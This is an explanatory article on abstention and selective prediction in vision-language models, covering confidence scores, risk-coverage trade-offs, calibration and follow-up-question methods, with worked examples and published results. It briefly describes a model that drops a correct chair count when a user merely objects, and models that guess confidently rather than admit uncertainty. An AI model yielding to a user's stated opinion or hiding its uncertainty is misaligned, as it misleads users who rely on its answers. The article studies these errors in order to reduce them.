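# Selective prediction and abstention in vision-language models: which errors they can remove

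## What it means for a vision-language model to abstain

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, someone might photograph a medicine box and ask what dose the label gives. The model's answer is sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. This matters most to people who cannot check the picture themselves, such as users with impaired vision, the example Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) give in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*.

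Abstention means declining to answer a question. The model can do this in its own words ("I can't read the label in this photo"), or an outside rule can withhold an answer the model has already produced. Either way, the user gets fewer answers and, if the method works, fewer wrong ones. A rule can withhold a wrong answer only if something measurable distinguishes it from the right ones.

### From image to answer

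Most VLMs join a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers that summarises its content. A connecting network then converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes them in one sequence with the question's tokens (words and word fragments). Some models, such as Llama-3.2-Vision, instead bring the image in through separate cross-attention layers. Like any language model, the VLM then computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

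Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, split this path from image to answer into three steps and argue that a model can fail to use the image at each one. The encoder may not carry the visual information into the internal representation. The representation may contain the information but have little effect on the next-token probabilities. Or the probabilities may shift, but the model may still give an answer that the image does not support. None of these failures stops the procedure. A model given a black square instead of a photograph still computes probabilities, so it can still produce an answer.

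### Why guessing pays

Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a language model to a very large body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that this stage pushes the model towards false statements even when the text contains no errors. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but people's birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has learned what birthdays look like will produce plausible guesses. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof concerns probability distributions in general, which may include images as well as text.

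Later training stages try to correct such errors, but developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Ranking models by accuracy can therefore favour one that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

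The standard formulation of visual question answering, the task of answering questions about images, also has no option to abstain, so Whitehead and colleagues added one.

### Coverage, selective risk and ranking

Selective prediction, an older idea from classification, lets a VLM abstain. The VLM produces an answer, a second function assigns it a confidence score, and the system releases the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, so it is undefined for a system that never answers.

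Suppose a VLM has answered ten questions, and someone has checked the answers and ranked them by confidence. In each row, the last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the system releases that answer and every answer above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 = 33% |
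| 0.88 | right | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.83 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 0.78 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 0.64 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 0.58 | right | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 3/9 = 33% |
| 0.33 | wrong | 100% | 4/10 = 40% |

With no threshold, the model answers every question and is wrong 40% of the time. At a threshold of 0.50, it gives eight answers, two of them wrong, for a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 25%. Both withheld answers were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves six answers, one of them wrong, so coverage falls to 60% and selective risk to 17%. The model now also withholds a correct answer, the one at 0.58, which is an example of over-abstention.

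At a threshold of 0.90, the risk rises back to 33% because one of the three remaining answers is wrong. The rule also discards four correct answers. A stricter threshold usually lowers risk by removing low-confidence answers, but the remaining error has a confidence of 0.92.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. A good confidence score keeps risk low even as coverage increases. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the quality of the ranking in one number. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has six right and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.92 has two right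 answers above it, the one at 0.64 has five, and the last two have six each. So 19 of the 24 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 0.79. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well the hedging in text-only models' answers separates right answers from wrong ones, and found an AUROC of 0.56.

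A model can be accurate and still have a poor risk-coverage curve. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models that Whitehead and colleagues tested, scored about 70% on their questions. But at 1% risk, it could answer only 6.8% of them when its top probability served as the confidence score. ViLBERT was 2.5 points less accurate but could answer slightly more, 7.5%. A separately trained selector raised CLIP-ViL's coverage to just under 16%, and a perfect selector, which withheld exactly the wrong answers, would have raised it to almost 66%. The gap between 16% and 66% came entirely from the confidence score, because the underlying answers were the same. These models date from 2022, so the figures are little guide to the coverage of today's models.

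### How sure is sure enough

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the answer has probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − c(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice exactly when p − c(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + c) > c, or

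p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of c = 3, the threshold is 3/4 = 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the best policy is to answer everything, so ordinary accuracy rewards guessing.

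At c = 3, releasing all ten answers above scores 6 − 12 = −6. The 0.50 threshold scores 6 − 6 = 0, the 0.75 threshold scores 5 − 3 = +2, and the 0.90 threshold scores 2 − 3 = −1. On real questions with a penalty of 10, CLIP-ViL lost about 153 points per hundred questions when it had to answer them all, and gained about 22 when it could abstain whenever its top probability fell below a threshold. With abstention, it answered 38% of the questions.

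The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern recognition systems. There, rejecting an input has a fixed cost, and the system should reject whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that cost. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, a rejection cost of 1/(1 + c) gives the same rule as a penalty of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a two-class example with a rejection cost of 0.2, equivalent to c = 4. The system commits to a class only when that class has a probability above 0.8, so it makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96.

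Some users cannot put a number on how bad a mistake is. A hospital might instead cap the error rate and answer as many questions as the cap allows, or fix the share of questions answered and minimize the error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a rule of Chow's form is optimal for either aim: answer when the expected loss is below a threshold, abstain when it is above, and if necessary choose at random with a set probability at the boundary. They also show that the score need not be a true probability as long as it ranks the inputs correctly. The threshold can then be set from labelled examples, as Whitehead and colleagues do.

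All this assumes that the score is reliable. Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors. For example, in their 2026 article Kalai and colleagues told four leading language models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how SimpleQA answers would be scored, at thresholds equivalent to several penalties. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than a system that never answered.

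### Unanswerable is not the same as likely wrong

A vision-language model can have two reasons to abstain. The question may be unanswerable because the image and text do not contain enough evidence to settle it, or the evidence may be there but this particular model is likely to get the answer wrong. Whitehead and colleagues treat the first as a property of the data and the second as uncertainty specific to one model. Research papers and product descriptions often fail to distinguish the two and describe both as "knowing when to say I don't know".

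If a sharp photograph shows 23 pigeons on a roof, the question "How many pigeons are there?" is answerable, because a patient person could count them. A VLM that is bad at counting should still abstain, while one that is better at it should answer.

Suppose a photograph shows an opaque mug on an office desk at nine in the morning, and the question is what the mug contains. No model can tell from the picture, but "coffee" may well be right. If such guesses succeed 80% of the time and the penalty is 3, Chow's rule favours answering, because it depends on how likely the answer is to be right and not on whether the photograph supports it. A user who wanted to know what the photograph shows would then get a guess based on what office mugs usually contain. Text-only models also often guess correctly without the information they need. *Wrong with Confidence* posed questions that lacked a needed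 referent, so that a model had to pick one itself, and nearly half the answers were still right (52% were wrong).

The two conditions can coincide. If a picture contains no dog, a question about the colour of the dog's collar has no right answer, and any colour the model names will be wrong. Whitehead and colleagues give an example of such a false-premise question. Their trained selector abstained on it, while a threshold on the model's top probability let a wrong answer through. They also found that some of the questions their systems declined to answer were ambiguous or unanswerable.

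The same method may not detect both unanswerable questions and likely errors, even though the two overlap. Whitehead and colleagues discuss an earlier selection method for text questions that did not generalize to unanswerable questions from the same domain. Testing also differs, because annotators can mark a question as unanswerable once for every model, while likely errors have to be measured separately for each model. Terven and colleagues, whose questions all have reference answers, study only likely errors.

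### Three ways for an answer to go wrong

Errors on answerable questions have different origins, and the origin affects whether any confidence score can pick them out. Three kinds matter most here.

A user photographs a carton of milk from across the kitchen and asks a vision-language model for the expiry date. A person can read the digits by zooming in, but they are too small for the model's encoder to resolve. The part of the model that writes the answer therefore gives a date without having received the evidence it needs.

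Another photograph shows a banana painted blue. When asked for its colour, the model answers "yellow". The blue covers half the frame, so the error is not due to fine detail. Bananas are nearly always yellow in text and in training pictures, and the answer follows that pattern instead of the image.

The last case can occur only in a conversation. A model correctly reports three chairs in a room. The user replies, "Are you sure? I count four," and the model apologises and changes its answer to four. The only new information is the user's stated opinion.

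A faulty process can also produce a right answer. A model that never uses the image will still correctly name the colour of an ordinary banana, probably with high confidence. The invented expiry date may happen to match. The user who objects may have counted correctly, in which case giving way improves the answer. Hong and Quan start from the possibility that a VLM can be right about an image without having used it. Coverage and selective risk cannot reveal this because both evaluate only the final answer. On a thousand photographs of yellow bananas, the model that ignores the images would have a selective risk of zero.

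## When abstaining can remove an error

One of the ten ranked answers in the earlier table was wrong with a confidence of 0.92. A threshold high enough to withhold it would also withhold every answer that scores lower, including four of the six right answers. A lower threshold could withhold the two wrong answers at the bottom without withholding any right ones.

Abstention can therefore remove an error and leave the system useful only if the score ranks the error below enough correct answers. If an error scores higher than most correct answers, any threshold that removes it also rejects those answers.

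The penalty for a mistake determines how many right answers are worth withholding to remove a wrong one. Suppose a stricter threshold withholds w more wrong answers and r more right ones. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −c and an abstention 0, the total score changes by cw − r, so the stricter threshold raises the score only if r < cw. In the table, moving the threshold from 0.75 to just above 0.92 withholds one more wrong answer and three more right ones. At a penalty of 3 this leaves the score unchanged, and at any lower penalty it lowers the score.

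Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a model's overall accuracy is a, this perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to a. At higher coverage, its accuracy is a divided by the coverage. For the ten answers, a = 0.6. At 80% coverage the limit is 0.6/0.8 = 75%, which the accuracy in the table matches. At 60% coverage the limit is 100%, but the accuracy in the table is only 83%, because the wrong answer scored 0.92 is accepted instead of the right one scored 0.58.

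Several things contribute to such a gap, including questions with no determinate answer, a model too weak for the task and a change in the kind of input. Rabanser and Papernot give ranking a separate term, which is the average chance of being right among the best possible selection of answers minus the same average among the answers the score selects. A better abstention score can shrink this term without changing any of the model's answers.

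### Adding up the types of error

A single error rate hides the fact that a score may rank some kinds of error low and others high. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right and h the share of those right answers that the rule withholds. For each type of error k, let eₖ be its share of all questions and dₖ the fraction of it that the rule catches. Then

coverage = a(1 − h) + Σ eₖ(1 − dₖ)

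selective risk = Σ eₖ(1 − dₖ) / coverage.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly, and makes 100 errors of each of three types, X, Y and Z. The abstention rule withholds 80 of the X errors, 30 of the Y errors and 10 of the Z errors, along with 105 correct answers.

| Answers | Before | Withheld | Released | Share before | Share of released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 105 | 595 | 70% | 76.8% |
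| Error X | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 2.6% |
| Error Y | 100 | 30 | 70 | 10% | 9.0% |
| Error Z | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 11.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 225 | 775 | 100% | 100% |

Coverage is 77.5%, and the error rate falls from 30% to 23.2% (180 of 775 answers). With a penalty of 3 per error, the total score rises from −200 to +55, so the rule is well worth having. But 160 of the 180 remaining errors are of types Y and Z.

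Users of this system see Z errors in 11.6% of the answers they receive, up from 10% before, because the rule withholds 22.5% of all answers but only 10% of the Z errors. In general, a type of error becomes rarer among the released answers only if the rule withholds a larger share of those errors than of all answers, that is, if dₖ > 1 − coverage.

The result also depends heavily on the mix of error types. If all 300 errors were of type X, the same rule would release 60 of them alongside 595 right answers, for a selective risk of 9.2%. If all 300 were of type Z, it would release 270, and the risk would be 31.2%, which is worse than with no abstention. A developer who tests the rule mostly on X errors therefore learns very little about how it will perform for users who mostly encounter Z errors.

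### Token probability

The score determines how many errors of each type a rule catches. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) sorts the usual scores for VLMs into three groups: the likelihood of the answer's tokens, the model's own report about its answer, and the agreement between repeated answers. A separately trained selector is another option.

Token probability is the confidence score that needs the least extra computation, since the model calculates it anyway. If the model picks from a fixed list of answers, the score is the top probability on the list. If it writes word by word, the score can be the product of the token probabilities or their average. The score falls when the probability is spread across several continuations. This often means that the model is close to giving a different answer, but sometimes the continuations are only different words for the same thing. Whitehead and colleagues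 show an example in which their system withheld a correct answer because the probability was split between synonyms.

A high token probability does not show whether the image affected the answer. If "yellow" is overwhelmingly likely after any question about a banana's colour, its probability will be high whether or not the pixels contributed. Other scores are designed to test for the image's effect.

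Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested token probability as a confidence score for BLIP, a VLM they fine-tuned on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about everyday photos. On held-out VQAv2 questions, withholding the least confident 40% of answers left almost no errors. The score worked much worse on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and on AdVQA, whose questions annotators wrote to defeat a VQA model. On these two datasets, withholding half the answers still left roughly 40% of the rest wrong.

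On the two harder sets, the rule rejected many right answers in OK-VQA because their confidence was low, and accepted many wrong answers in AdVQA because their confidence was high. More recent models also give wrong answers with high confidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the 20% of each model's answers that depended least on the image and counted those that were wrong but had above-median confidence. They made up 25–30% of this group for most models on HallusionBench, a benchmark of misleading figures and illusions, and 5–15% on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present.

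### Stated confidence

A user without access to token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model generates that number as text, so it reflects what the model has learned to write in that position. Models tend to write the same few numbers, and a score that is 0.9 for nearly every answer is of little use for ranking them.

Token probability mostly outperforms stated confidence in comparisons of the two. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) measured both for Phi-3.5-Vision on the benchmarks MMBench, MMStar and ConBench. Token probability had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.61 and 0.81, while stated confidence had 0.64, 0.45 and 0.63. On MMStar, stated confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether stated confidence follows from the model's written reasoning. When parts of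 that reasoning varied, the confidence that Qwen3-VL-8B stated in its visual perception barely changed in 64–73% of cases. After training meant to calibrate the model, the figure was 70–79%.

A variant asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. In tests on text-only models, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) replaced the average token likelihood with such a self-check. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised coverage at 10% error from 0.9% to 46.3%. But on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the self-check worsened the ranking for two of the other models. A misconception that produces a wrong answer can also raise the probability of "yes".

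### Agreement between answers

Another approach is to draw several answers to the same question, with some randomness in word choice, and count how many match. This needs no access to the model's internals. It works on errors that come from something like guessing, because separate guesses tend to differ. If the model invents an expiry date for a distant milk carton, it might give 4 May in one sample and 11 June in the next.

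Some errors recur every time the model is sampled. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Such an error gets the highest possible agreement score. A right answer can at best tie with it, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC for separating these errors from right answers by agreement cannot exceed 0.5. If 80% of the right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is 0.4. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports experiments in which detectors based on consistency do worse than chance on self-consistent errors.

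Reasoning at length before answering may make the problem worse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of language models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A high log-probability for the answer could even predict correctness with reasoning off but error with it on. These were text tasks, but *The Cost of Reasoning* finds that step-by-step reasoning makes VLMs overconfident.

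Khan and Fu vary the question instead. Their method gives the image and the VLM's answer to a second, smaller model, which writes questions that fit the answer. The VLM then answers these questions, and the score is the share of its replies that match the original answer. Many of the generated questions are not real rephrasings. For a surfing photo and the answer "1", the smaller model wrote "how many people are in the picture?" but also "what is white on the ground?". The score still correlated with accuracy on all three datasets, though most weakly on AdVQA.

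On OK-VQA, BLIP could answer 25% of all questions at 20% risk. At the same risk, it could answer 44% of the questions where all five rephrasings agreed, but only about 40% of questions met that condition, so this is about 18% of the whole dataset. The experiment shows that consistent answers are safer, but not that a strict consistency filter lets the system answer more questions at the same risk.

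On AdVQA, even restricting answers to the safer group helped little. At 20% risk, coverage was 1% with or without the consistency requirement. At 30% risk, coverage fell from 9% to 4% when the answers to all five rephrasings had to agree. A question designed to trigger a particular wrong answer probably still triggers it after rewording.

### A trained selector

Whitehead and colleagues trained a small network, the selector, to predict whether a VLM's answer was right. The selector used the VLM's internal representations of the question, the image and the two combined, along with the answer probabilities. The table gives the coverage they reached at 1% risk. Vector scaling is a calibration method that adjusts the model's raw score for each possible answer separately.

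| VLM | Accuracy | Top probability | Vector scaling | Selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64.6% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 60.3% |
| ViLBERT | 67.5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 63.0% |
| VisualBERT | 68.4% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 10.7% | 64.0% |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.0% | 6.8% | 12.4% | 15.7% | 65.7% |

Because these models are old, the source of the improvement matters more than the coverage figures. A selector for CLIP-ViL that received only the question, or only the image, had a coverage of 0.02% or less at 1% risk on the validation questions. Coverage was 5.1% with only the answer probabilities and 13.3% with only the combined representation of image and question. So the internal states contained signs of error that the answer probabilities did not. Extra data alone did not explain the improvement, because training the VLM itself on the selector's training questions raised accuracy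 but gave lower coverage at low risk than the selector did.

A selector must be trained on labelled mistakes, in this case using 86,000 questions, and it learns the kinds of mistake that appear among them. In a later design, *SIEVES* (2026), the selector evaluates the visual evidence offered for an answer. The paper reports up to six times the coverage of selectors that do not use such evidence.

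### Taking frames away

A confidence score might work well on ordinary inputs but fail when the input contains less evidence. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The questions were split equally among causes, the order of events and things visible in a single frame. The model received 15 to 18 frames per video and returned an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. A rule outside the model withheld answers whose confidence was below a threshold.

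| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.63 | 87.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Risk falls at every step, but the trade-off is less smooth than Ortiz describes. The model repeatedly outputs the same confidence values, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the rule has only a few distinct settings in practice. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 changes almost nothing, and the next step rejects most of the remaining answers.

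Ortiz then repeated the questions with six frames per video. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and the mean fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. In a separate run that asked for a single letter, the average probability of the chosen option rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence.

The results support a weaker claim. As Ortiz acknowledges, losing two thirds of the frames is not the same as losing two thirds of the information, and accuracy on the answered questions fell by only 3.8 points. Confidence should fall about as much as accuracy, and mean stated confidence fell by 2.8 points. With fewer frames, the 0.71 threshold withheld more answers, which lowered coverage from 63.7% to 53.7% and kept selective risk at about 9%. In the paper's main illustration, the model needs to see how one dog holds another down. With six frames,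 it answers wrongly at a confidence of 0.70, so the 0.71 threshold would have withheld that answer.

The token probabilities look worse. When the model saw only the second half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.7%, but the average top probability stayed at 0.87. That drop in accuracy is about 11 questions, so the result is suggestive at best.

The breakdown by question type is more worrying than the totals. The published accuracies and coverages at the 0.71 threshold imply these counts:

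| Question type | Answered, full frames | Wrong | Answered, six frames | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Order of events | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| Single-frame facts | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |
| All | 191 | 18 | 161 | 15 |

The rule withheld more answers and let through fewer mistakes on questions about causes and the order of events. On questions about single-frame facts, it let through just as many answers but nearly twice as many mistakes. The overall risk stayed at 9% because the fall in some errors offset the rise in others. The counts are small and come from one model and one dataset, but they fit what we would expect from summing over error types, since the overall risk can stay the same while one kind of error gets through more often.

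### Would better calibration solve this?

Calibrating the scores would not necessarily fix these failures. A score is calibrated if 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, 60% of those scored 0.6 are right, and so on. Chow's rule is optimal when it has the true probabilities, but a calibrated score may not provide them.

Calibration concerns the average accuracy of all answers with the same score. If a model is right 70% of the time and every answer gets a score of 0.7, the score is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the answers, so its AUROC is 0.5. If every right answer instead got 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50, the score would be badly calibrated but would separate right from wrong perfectly.

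In the invented example, suppose all 775 released answers have the same score. Calibration would set it to 595/775, or about 0.77. The system would then release them all at a penalty of 3, where the threshold is 0.75, and withhold them all at a penalty of 4, where the threshold is 0.8. The calibrated score helps the operator decide whether the group as a whole is worth answering, but no threshold on it can withhold the 90 Z errors and keep the 595 right answers.

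Many calibration methods apply a single increasing function to every score, which changes the scores but not their order. Rabanser and Papernot point out that the accepted answers at any given coverage therefore stay the same.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a slight exception. It divides all of a model's raw answer scores (logits) by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. This can change the ranking of questions by confidence, although Whitehead and colleagues left the method out of their tests on the grounds that it does not. Suppose one question has a single rival answer, whose logit is 1 below the top one, and another question has ten rivals, each 4 below. The top probabilities are 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 and 1/(1 + 10e⁻⁴) = 0.85. With T = 2 they become 0.62 and 0.42, which reverses the order. Rabanser and Papernot consider the benefit of such reversals real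 but small. In their image-classification tests, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but barely changed the gap to a perfect ranking. Averaging five independently trained networks narrowed the gap most.

The evidence on vector scaling is mixed. It raised coverage at 1% risk for all four of Whitehead and colleagues' models, and nearly doubled it for CLIP-ViL. But Rabanser and Papernot cite later work in which vector scaling consistently made the ranking worse. Because it treats each possible answer differently, it can improve or worsen the ranking.

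A confidence score can also look well calibrated but be useless for detecting errors. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared Qwen2-VL's internal confidence with its stated confidence on clear images, where the model was right 99% of the time. Both were nearly always high, so both looked well calibrated. At detecting errors, the internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 and the stated confidence 0.49.

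A stricter requirement than average calibration is that the score be calibrated within every identifiable group of inputs, such as questions about unusually coloured fruit. This property is called multicalibration, and Rabanser and Papernot discuss a result showing that a model with it is equivalent to one that can accurately predict its own errors. Multicalibration would help, but it requires a score that depends on whatever distinguishes each group. If a model's accuracy differs between blue and yellow bananas, a score that is the same for both cannot be calibrated for each. The score therefore needs new information, which could come from a trained selector, from training the model to report its confidence, or from another look at the image.

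### Looking for more evidence

Strict thresholds can waste a great many right answers. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, give the example of BLIP2, a 2023 VLM, on A-OKVQA, a set of image questions that require common sense. With a limit of 10% errors, a plain threshold let BLIP2 answer fewer than 4% of the questions and withheld 94% of its correct answers. Their method, ReCoVERR, tries to rescue some of those answers by asking the VLM further questions about the same image. It works as follows, for a chosen limit r on the error rate:

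1. The VLM answers the question and gives a confidence. If this reaches the usual threshold, the system releases the answer and stops.
2. Otherwise a language model turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "the colours on the bus match the UK flag".
3. An object detector and a captioning model produce general descriptions of the image as a first body of evidence.
4. A language model writes ten simpler questions that bear on the original one, and the VLM answers each of them with a confidence.
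5. The system keeps a reply as reliable if its confidence is at least 1 − r, which is 0.8 for a 20% limit.
6. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another estimates how probable the original statement is if the reply is true, and again if it is false. The reply counts as relevant if the two estimates differ by at least 0.2.
7. The same model reads all the reliable and relevant evidence together. If it gives the statement a probability of at least 0.9, the system releases the original answer. If not, it returns to step 4, and after ten rounds it abstains.

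In the bus example, the VLM answered "U.K." with a confidence of 0.53. When asked what colour the bus was, it answered "yellow and blue" with a confidence of 0.93. Those colours don't match the UK flag, so the system abstained. In another case, the VLM answered "vegetarian" with a confidence of 0.57 when asked who usually eats the food in a photo. It had much higher confidence that the photo showed plant-based ingredients and no meat, so the system released the answer.

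A lower threshold could not have usefully separated these two cases, because it uses only the confidence score, and 0.53 and 0.57 are nearly the same. The follow-up questions produce new scores for simpler facts, on which the VLM may be more reliable. These scores can move a right answer above wrong ones that had similar confidence.

| VLM (20% error limit, A-OKVQA) | Coverage, threshold only | Risk | Coverage, ReCoVERR | Risk |
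|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, uncalibrated | 24.1% | 14.9% | 47.3% | 21.7% |
| BLIP2, calibrated | 21.9% | 11.9% | 36.7% | 16.1% |
| InstructBLIP, calibrated | 56.6% | 17.5% | 65.0% | 18.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.3% | 16.5% | 72.7% | 19.5% |

ReCoVERR raised coverage by between 8 and 23 points, and only uncalibrated BLIP2 exceeded the error limit. Some of that gain came from allowing more errors, since the plain threshold had kept the error rate below the limit. Per hundred questions, calibrated BLIP2 gave about 2.6 wrong answers with the threshold alone and about 5.9 with ReCoVERR, while the total number of answers rose by 14.8. So about 22% of the added answers were wrong, compared with about 26% for InstructBLIP and 33% for LLaVA-1.5. The method was supposed to add answers that were wrong at most 20% of the time, and it stayed within the overall limit partly because the original answers were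 more accurate than the limit required. With a limit of 10%, there was less room for added errors, and every version of ReCoVERR exceeded the limit, by up to about four points.

The reliability check in step 5 matters most. When Srinivasan and colleagues lowered the required confidence from 0.8 to 0.5, the risk for calibrated BLIP2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. Removing the relevance check made no difference to the risk for BLIP2 or InstructBLIP. The reliability check depends on calibration because it assumes that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

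*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) adds a statistical guarantee to gathering evidence before abstaining. Its method breaks a response into claims and uses labelled examples to find the lowest threshold at which an upper bound on the error rate stays within a chosen limit. The error rate then stays within that limit with a chosen probability, provided that new claims resemble the labelled ones. The guarantee covers the overall rate of false claims, not the rate of any particular kind, so errors of type Z could still make up most of the remaining errors.

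Follow-up questions also help only when the replies are reliable. If the digits on the milk carton are too small for the encoder, the month is no easier to read than the full date, and a confident guess would pass the reliability check. ReCoVERR never examines an answer that clears the first threshold, so if the model says with high confidence that the blue banana is yellow, the system releases that answer at step 1.

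## Errors from evidence that is missing or was not seen

A vision-language model can invent the date on the distant milk carton for three reasons. The photo may not show the date, because a thumb covers it or the picture is blurred. The encoder may lose the digits when it turns patches of pixels into visual tokens. Or the language model may not use the digits when it writes the answer, even though the tokens contain them.

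When a model answers a question about a date without seeing or using its digits, the answer is probably wrong, so a good confidence score should be low, but whether it can be low depends on the cause. A covered or blurred date leaves a visible gap in the image, which could lower the score. If the encoder loses the digits, no score computed from the model's internal states can recover them, although a trained selector may still learn that answers about small text are more likely to be wrong. If the digits are encoded but unused, the output probabilities may be the same as if the digits were absent, but a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal states) might detect the problem.

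### Evidence missing from the image

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested the first case with MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions, about 45% of them unanswerable. To make the unanswerable questions, they took answerable ones from two existing benchmarks, one of exam questions with figures and one of questions about long documents. They damaged the evidence, for example by masking part of a figure, hiding a page or adding a caption that contradicts the rest of the document. They discarded a damaged question if two VLMs could both still justify an answer. This filter may make the results look better than they should, because the two VLMs came from the same model families as the systems under test and probably removed some of the questions those systems handle worst.

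The table compares two prompts. The standard prompt does not mention abstention, but the model may still abstain. The strict prompt states consequences for wrong answers.

| Model and question set | Abstained on unanswerable, standard | Abstained on unanswerable, strict | Right on answerable, standard | Right on answerable, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exams | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
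| GPT-5, exams | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, exams | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, documents | 3.6% | 37.9% | 58.2% | 59.8% |

Under the standard prompt, these 2025 models almost never abstained. Abstention jumped under the strict prompt, and Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the models have signs of uncertainty but suppress them. The published rates fit this explanation better than a general increase in caution. On the exam questions, GPT-5's abstention rose by about 32 points on unanswerable questions but only about 10 on answerable ones.

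On the 300 answerable exam questions, the strict prompt made GPT-5 lose roughly 20 right answers and avoid roughly 10 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake is more than twice the credit for a right answer. On the 253 unanswerable questions, it prevented about 80 answers without losing any right ones. An operator whose users rarely ask unanswerable questions would therefore gain much less from this prompt than the benchmark results suggest.

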